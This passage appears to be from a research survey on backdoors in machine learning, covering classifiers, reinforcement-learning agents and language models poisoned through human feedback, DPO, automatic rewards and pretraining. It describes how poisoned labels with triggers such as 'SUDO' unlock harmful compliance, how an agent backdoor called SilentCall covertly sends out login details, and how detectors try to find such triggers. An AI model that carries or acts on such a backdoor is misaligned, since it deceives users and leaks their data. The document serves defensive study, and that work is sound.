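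They prove that any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples is also efficiently defendable. The defender trains a copy of the function and flags inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose the altered function differs from the original on one input in 100,000, and the defender uses it to label 1,000 random inputs for training. There is at least a 99% chance that none of the labels is affected. If the copy is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, it will disagree with the altered function on the trigger at least 94% of the time. If the function is unaltered, the defender will raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary inputs.

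Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed depends mainly on the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the functions in the class are. With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning, as it is for small decision trees. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size.

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) propose running the classifier on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change or encode the signature so that it survives the noise.

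Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead use the structure of the correct answers. Suppose the correct label is always the parity (odd or even) of some unknown set of the input's bits. The defender never shows the model the suspicious input $x$. They pick a random input $r$, ask for the labels of $r$ and of $x \oplus r$, which is $x$ with the bits flipped wherever $r$ has a 1, and combine the two:

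$$f(x)=f(x\oplus r)\oplus f(r).$$

Each question on its own is completely random, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of $r$ makes errors very rare. The paper proves such results when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. It also gives a method that cleans the whole model when the labels are close to a function dominated by a few simple wave-like components.

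### What carries over to agents

These theorems concern classifiers, but the result based on digital signatures extends fairly directly to agents. A tester who runs a policy in a simulator is still only querying a function, so if the simulator is efficient, the tester cannot find the backdoor without forging a signature, even with longer runs. Black-box searches such as PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse would therefore fail against this kind of backdoor, however well they worked on learned ones.

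Such a trigger would be even harder to use than other state-dependent triggers, though, because the signature must be exact. A printed patch cannot carry it, and camera noise would corrupt the digits unless the attacker added error correction. The result also covers only tests made before the trigger appears, so a monitor watching the running agent could still detect what the agent does afterwards.

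Reinforcement learning usually trains every layer of the network, so the white-box result applies less well to it. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether their hidden direction would survive such training.

The positive results depend on conditions that agents rarely meet. A defender could train a copy of a policy on its clean behaviour and watch for inputs where the two disagree, but Christiano and colleagues' guarantee requires a trigger picked at random from ordinary inputs. Real attackers choose their triggers, often ones that never occur in clean play. Other results assume that the correct output is a linear or simple polynomial function of the input, and there is no reason to think that the best move in Breakout is such a function of the pixels.

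The backdoors that researchers have tested on agents are much less well hidden than the theory allows. In most cases, the agent learns the trigger from poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, because of statistical defences such as spectral signatures. Those filters did poorly on BAFFLE, but that is weak evidence that no efficient test could find the backdoor. The hard-coded backdoors in *PolicyGuard* are closer to the signature construction, and searches for their triggers did no better than chance.

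Some results do concern sequential decisions. The guarantee for the projection defence is one, but it excludes triggers that resemble normal variation. On the attacker's side, Vyas and colleagues bound the difference in return between a clean policy and one altered by InfrectroRL, when no trigger is present:

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right].$$

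Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\delta$ limits how much the environment's transitions differ under the two policies, $B$ measures the weights that the attacker removes, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the policy's random actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is tighter than the obvious limit of 100 only if $\delta$ is below about 0.005 and $B/\sigma$ is below 0.5.

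Even then, it covers only average returns and assumes a network with one hidden layer and continuous actions, which does not describe the Atari agents in the experiments.

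## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model is the policy. Its observation is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and it usually gets a reward only after finishing an answer. In most of the attacks studied, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

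### Where the reward comes from, and where poison can enter

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe four stages:

1. Developers train a language model on example conversations.
2. Annotators write prompts, the model writes two answers to each, and the annotators mark the better one.
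3. Developers train a reward model to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the language model to earn high scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the annotators' choices without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checks instead of human preferences. A program rewards the model if its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests.

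An attacker can mislabel preferences, tamper with the reward model, add prompts to the training tasks, or alter the checking program. A developer can compare the reward model or the checking program with a trusted copy, but has no trusted copy of the labels and prompts, which often come from many strangers.

### Poisoned human feedback

Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator using about 42,500 conversations in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of these conversations, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was labeled as better. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters then scored the safer answer higher.

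| Poisoned labels | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 mislabelled conversations were enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

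Passing the backdoor on to the language model took far more poisoned data. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters learned it only when 5% of the labels were poisoned, although the reward model was almost as corrupted at 4% as at 5%. Rando and Tramèr point out that more poisoned data also means more prompts containing the trigger in the last stage, where the language model must produce a harmful answer before it can be rewarded for one. Training for two passes instead of one made the attack work at 3%, though less well than at 5%. Poisoning only prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but that backdoor had little effect on other topics.

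The attack depends on two practices that developers could change. One annotator both writes the prompt and ranks the answers, so having someone else rank the answers would usually produce an honest label. Developers also reuse the annotators' prompts in the last stage, reinforcement learning. If those prompts came from another source, the trigger would probably never appear in that stage.

### Filtering preference labels

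A filter for harmful text would not identify the poisoned conversations, because honest annotators also write harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse. A defender could train a reward model on trusted labels and flag every conversation where its prediction differs from the annotator's label. This would also flag many honest conversations, because a clean reward model's predictions differ from about 27% of the honest labels in this dataset. If 5% of the labels were poisoned, the filter would flag about 1,560 poisoned conversations and 10,900 honest ones. If 0.5% were poisoned, it would flag about 156 poisoned conversations and 11,400 honest ones.

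Counting repeated phrases should work much better against a fixed trigger, since more than 200 prompts would end in "SUDO". It would probably fail against *GREAT* (2025), an attack that poisons preference data and uses expressions of emotion as triggers. Rando and Tramèr call for scalable ways to detect malicious feedback but do not test a filter.

### Direct preference optimisation: fewer labels, better chosen

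Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same dataset and the same kind of label swapping against DPO. A model trained with DPO has an implied reward for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO and $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps to it. The attacker first trains a clean model and finds the conversations where the preferred answer's implied reward exceeds the other's by the most. The attacker then poisons those conversations.

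GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 after five passes of training, poisoning 0.5% of the conversations gave a rating of 3.42 when the attacker selected them and 2.26 when they were random. Random poisoning needed 4% of the conversations to reach 3.43, so about 212 selected conversations were about as harmful as 1,700 random ones.

DPO is usually reported to need less poisoned data than PPO, 0.5% compared with 5%. Most of that difference comes from choosing the most influential conversations to poison. When the conversations were chosen at random, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. Finding the influential ones requires a close copy of the victim's model, because they differ between models. The most influential 0.5% of conversations for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

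A defender with a clean version of the same model could also use this score. After the attacker swaps the labels, those on the selected conversations conflict most strongly with the clean model. A defender who reviews the most conflicting labels first should find the swapped ones early, along with honest mistakes.

### Automatic rewards

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Backdoors in RLVR* what they believe to be the first backdoor planted through training with automatic checks. The attacker adds 200 poisoned prompts to a set of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks in mathematics, science or programming. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary task with a harmful request and includes long instructions that serve as the trigger. These instructions lead the model to leave the task unanswered if it refuses the harmful request, so it can earn the reward only by complying.

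The training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two of eight answers comply and earn 1, while six refuse and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the compliant answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the refusals −0.58.

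In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rate rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Guo and colleagues report that 200 samples were enough regardless of the dataset's size. The instructions alone account for some of the effect. On one benchmark, they raised a clean model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 18%, compared with 59% for the backdoored model.

Recomputing the rewards reveals neither this attack nor Daze, the simulator attack. The prompts are easier to spot because harmful requests are out of place among mathematics problems. A filter for harmful text might therefore work here, even though it fails on preference data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long triggers are easier to detect than the short ones used in supervised attacks.

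They also planted backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter model, both by supervised training and by reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, using 200 poisoned samples each time. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, and CROW retrains the model to make its layers more consistent.

| Test | No poison | Supervised training | Automatic rewards |
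|---|---|---|---|
| Requests like those in training | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Harmful agent and coding tasks | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| With CleanGen | 13.5% | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| With CROW | 13.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

Supervised training also reduced the model's average benchmark score from 45.6 to 42.7, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 45.5. The comparison covers only one small model, and neither defence is a detector. Still, the results suggest that a defence tested on supervised backdoors may not work on those planted by reinforcement learning.

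### The 250-document result

Researchers used to describe poisoning risk mainly as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this percentage matters. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, looked at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It does not involve reinforcement learning.

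Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the text, as an earlier study assumed, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. A limit on the percentage of untrusted data therefore gives less protection as datasets grow.

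Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that the pattern also holds for automatic rewards, though on much smaller datasets. It is unclear whether it holds for human feedback, because Rando and Tramèr did not vary the size of the dataset, but their two-pass experiment is some evidence against it. Two passes at 3% exposed the model to more poisoned data than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor.

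The result is also a limited measure of danger, because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and further training on clean text weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

### Recovering triggers planted through human feedback

A 2024 competition provides the most direct evidence on finding backdoors planted through reinforcement learning. The organisers trained five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each, using RLHF with 25% of the labels poisoned (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). Each model had its own trigger, such as "ILoveAppleJuice" or a string of digits and punctuation. Contestants had to find a short suffix for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a clean reward model.

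A suffix of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001 allows about $3\times10^{22}$ combinations. The best two of the 12 entries narrowed the search by comparing the models. RLHF had made unusually large changes to the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the model. For four of the models, the winning team cut the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates, which leaves at most about 900 million combinations. The team then searched these by making random changes to suffixes.

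Only one submitted suffix matched a trigger exactly, and another differed from one only by an exclamation mark. The winning team's total score was −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the real triggers and 12.0 for no suffix. For one model, the team's suffix produced more harmful answers than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it, so it was an effective attack that did not identify what the poisoner had planted.

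The contestants had advantages that an ordinary defender lacks. They knew that every model had a backdoor, and they had five versions of the same model, each poisoned differently. The poisoning rate was also five times what Rando and Tramèr had needed. The competition included no clean models, so it does not provide a false positive rate.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a newer method on two of these models. It works as follows:

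1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run both models on a broad set of other prompts.
3. Rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. On the two competition models, triggered prompts scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts without the exact trigger scored 8 and 6. However, Haselhorst and colleagues needed the real triggers for this measurement. They acknowledge that the method isn't expected to locate an arbitrary string unlike anything else in the test prompts.

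The method works better when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. One of the researchers' own models, which they poisoned by supervised training, quotes the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter also scored high, which would give an auditor a strong clue. The method ranks prompts rather than classifying models, so it has no recall or false positive rate for whole models. If the threshold were set so that 5% of ordinary prompt groups exceed it, about 26 of the 518 groups would be flagged even in a clean model.

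Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot evade the method without losing the backdoor. In their test, an attacker trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. But in one setting, this moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 31st, just below the 5% threshold, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

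### Scanners and probes tested on other backdoors

Most other detectors have been tested on backdoors that researchers planted by supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs:

- **Leaked training data.** When prompted with the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
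- **Unusual attention.** The model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- **Tolerance.** Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner collects leaked text, extracts suspicious phrases, and scores each phrase as a possible trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor gives a fixed response, a recall of 87.8%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, where the response varies.

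Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's weights and may miss some kinds of backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of leaked training data in their own backdoored model, so the scanner's first step may not always work.

The tolerance that the scanner exploits resembles the "pseudo triggers" of game-playing agents. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models. Training on near misses can reduce this tolerance, as it did for game agents. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses near misses such as "Maintenance mode:", a harmless decoy for the trigger "Deployment mode:". Its method looks for the trigger in the fine-tuned model's weights. Against three attackers who tried to hide the signal, one version recovered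 8 of 12 triggers and an improved version recovered all 12.

A probe detects triggered prompts rather than the trigger itself. The defender computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the prompt when the sum is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports AUROCs above 0.99 for probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a trigger. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of examples without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language when the prompt contains a fixed phrase. That study compared known triggered prompts with controls, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts to learn from.

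### Meanings, situations and text from strangers

A game agent's trigger is usually a patch or a series of moves, but a language model's trigger can also be the meaning of a text or the situation in which the model is used. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that misbehave when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gives a particular year. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the trigger can be the user's location, internet address or language. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and notes that a trigger can also be split across several messages. These triggers are all in-distribution, so a search for odd strings would miss them.

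Testers can still vary the obvious conditions. Running 100 requests with each of 20 years takes only 2,000 runs. But the number grows quickly when the trigger combines conditions. Combining 20 years, 200 countries and 50 languages gives 200,000 combinations for each request.

A defender of a language model also lacks a small, clean environment to use as a baseline. A few thousand games of Breakout cover most of the situations a Breakout agent will encounter, but 10,000 conversations cover only a small part of what people ask a chatbot. A monitor calibrated on those conversations may raise false alarms on unfamiliar subjects, as detectors for robots did on new tasks.

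Tool-using agents are language models that can search the web, read email or run programs. They read text written by strangers, so an attacker can put the trigger on a web page and wait for the agent to read it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes one attack, BadAgent, in which text from the agent's environment can trigger harmful actions. Digital-signature triggers, which camera noise would corrupt on a robot, could also be practical here because text preserves every character exactly.

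In SilentCall, another attack described there, the agent works normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, it sends out login details alongside the action the user asked for, without mentioning this in its reply. It did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. SilentCall's developers showed that a defender could catch it by monitoring the agent's actions, sampling more varied responses, or examining the distribution of its weights.

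BadAgent and SilentCall were planted by fine-tuning rather than by reinforcement learning, so they show only the general danger of backdoored agents. The closest result for reinforcement learning comes from Guo and colleagues, whose backdoor also worked on agent and coding tasks that were not in its training data. Monitoring an agent's actions can miss a backdoor, as it can with robots, because an agent that often sends email for its user could leak data in a message that looks like the others.
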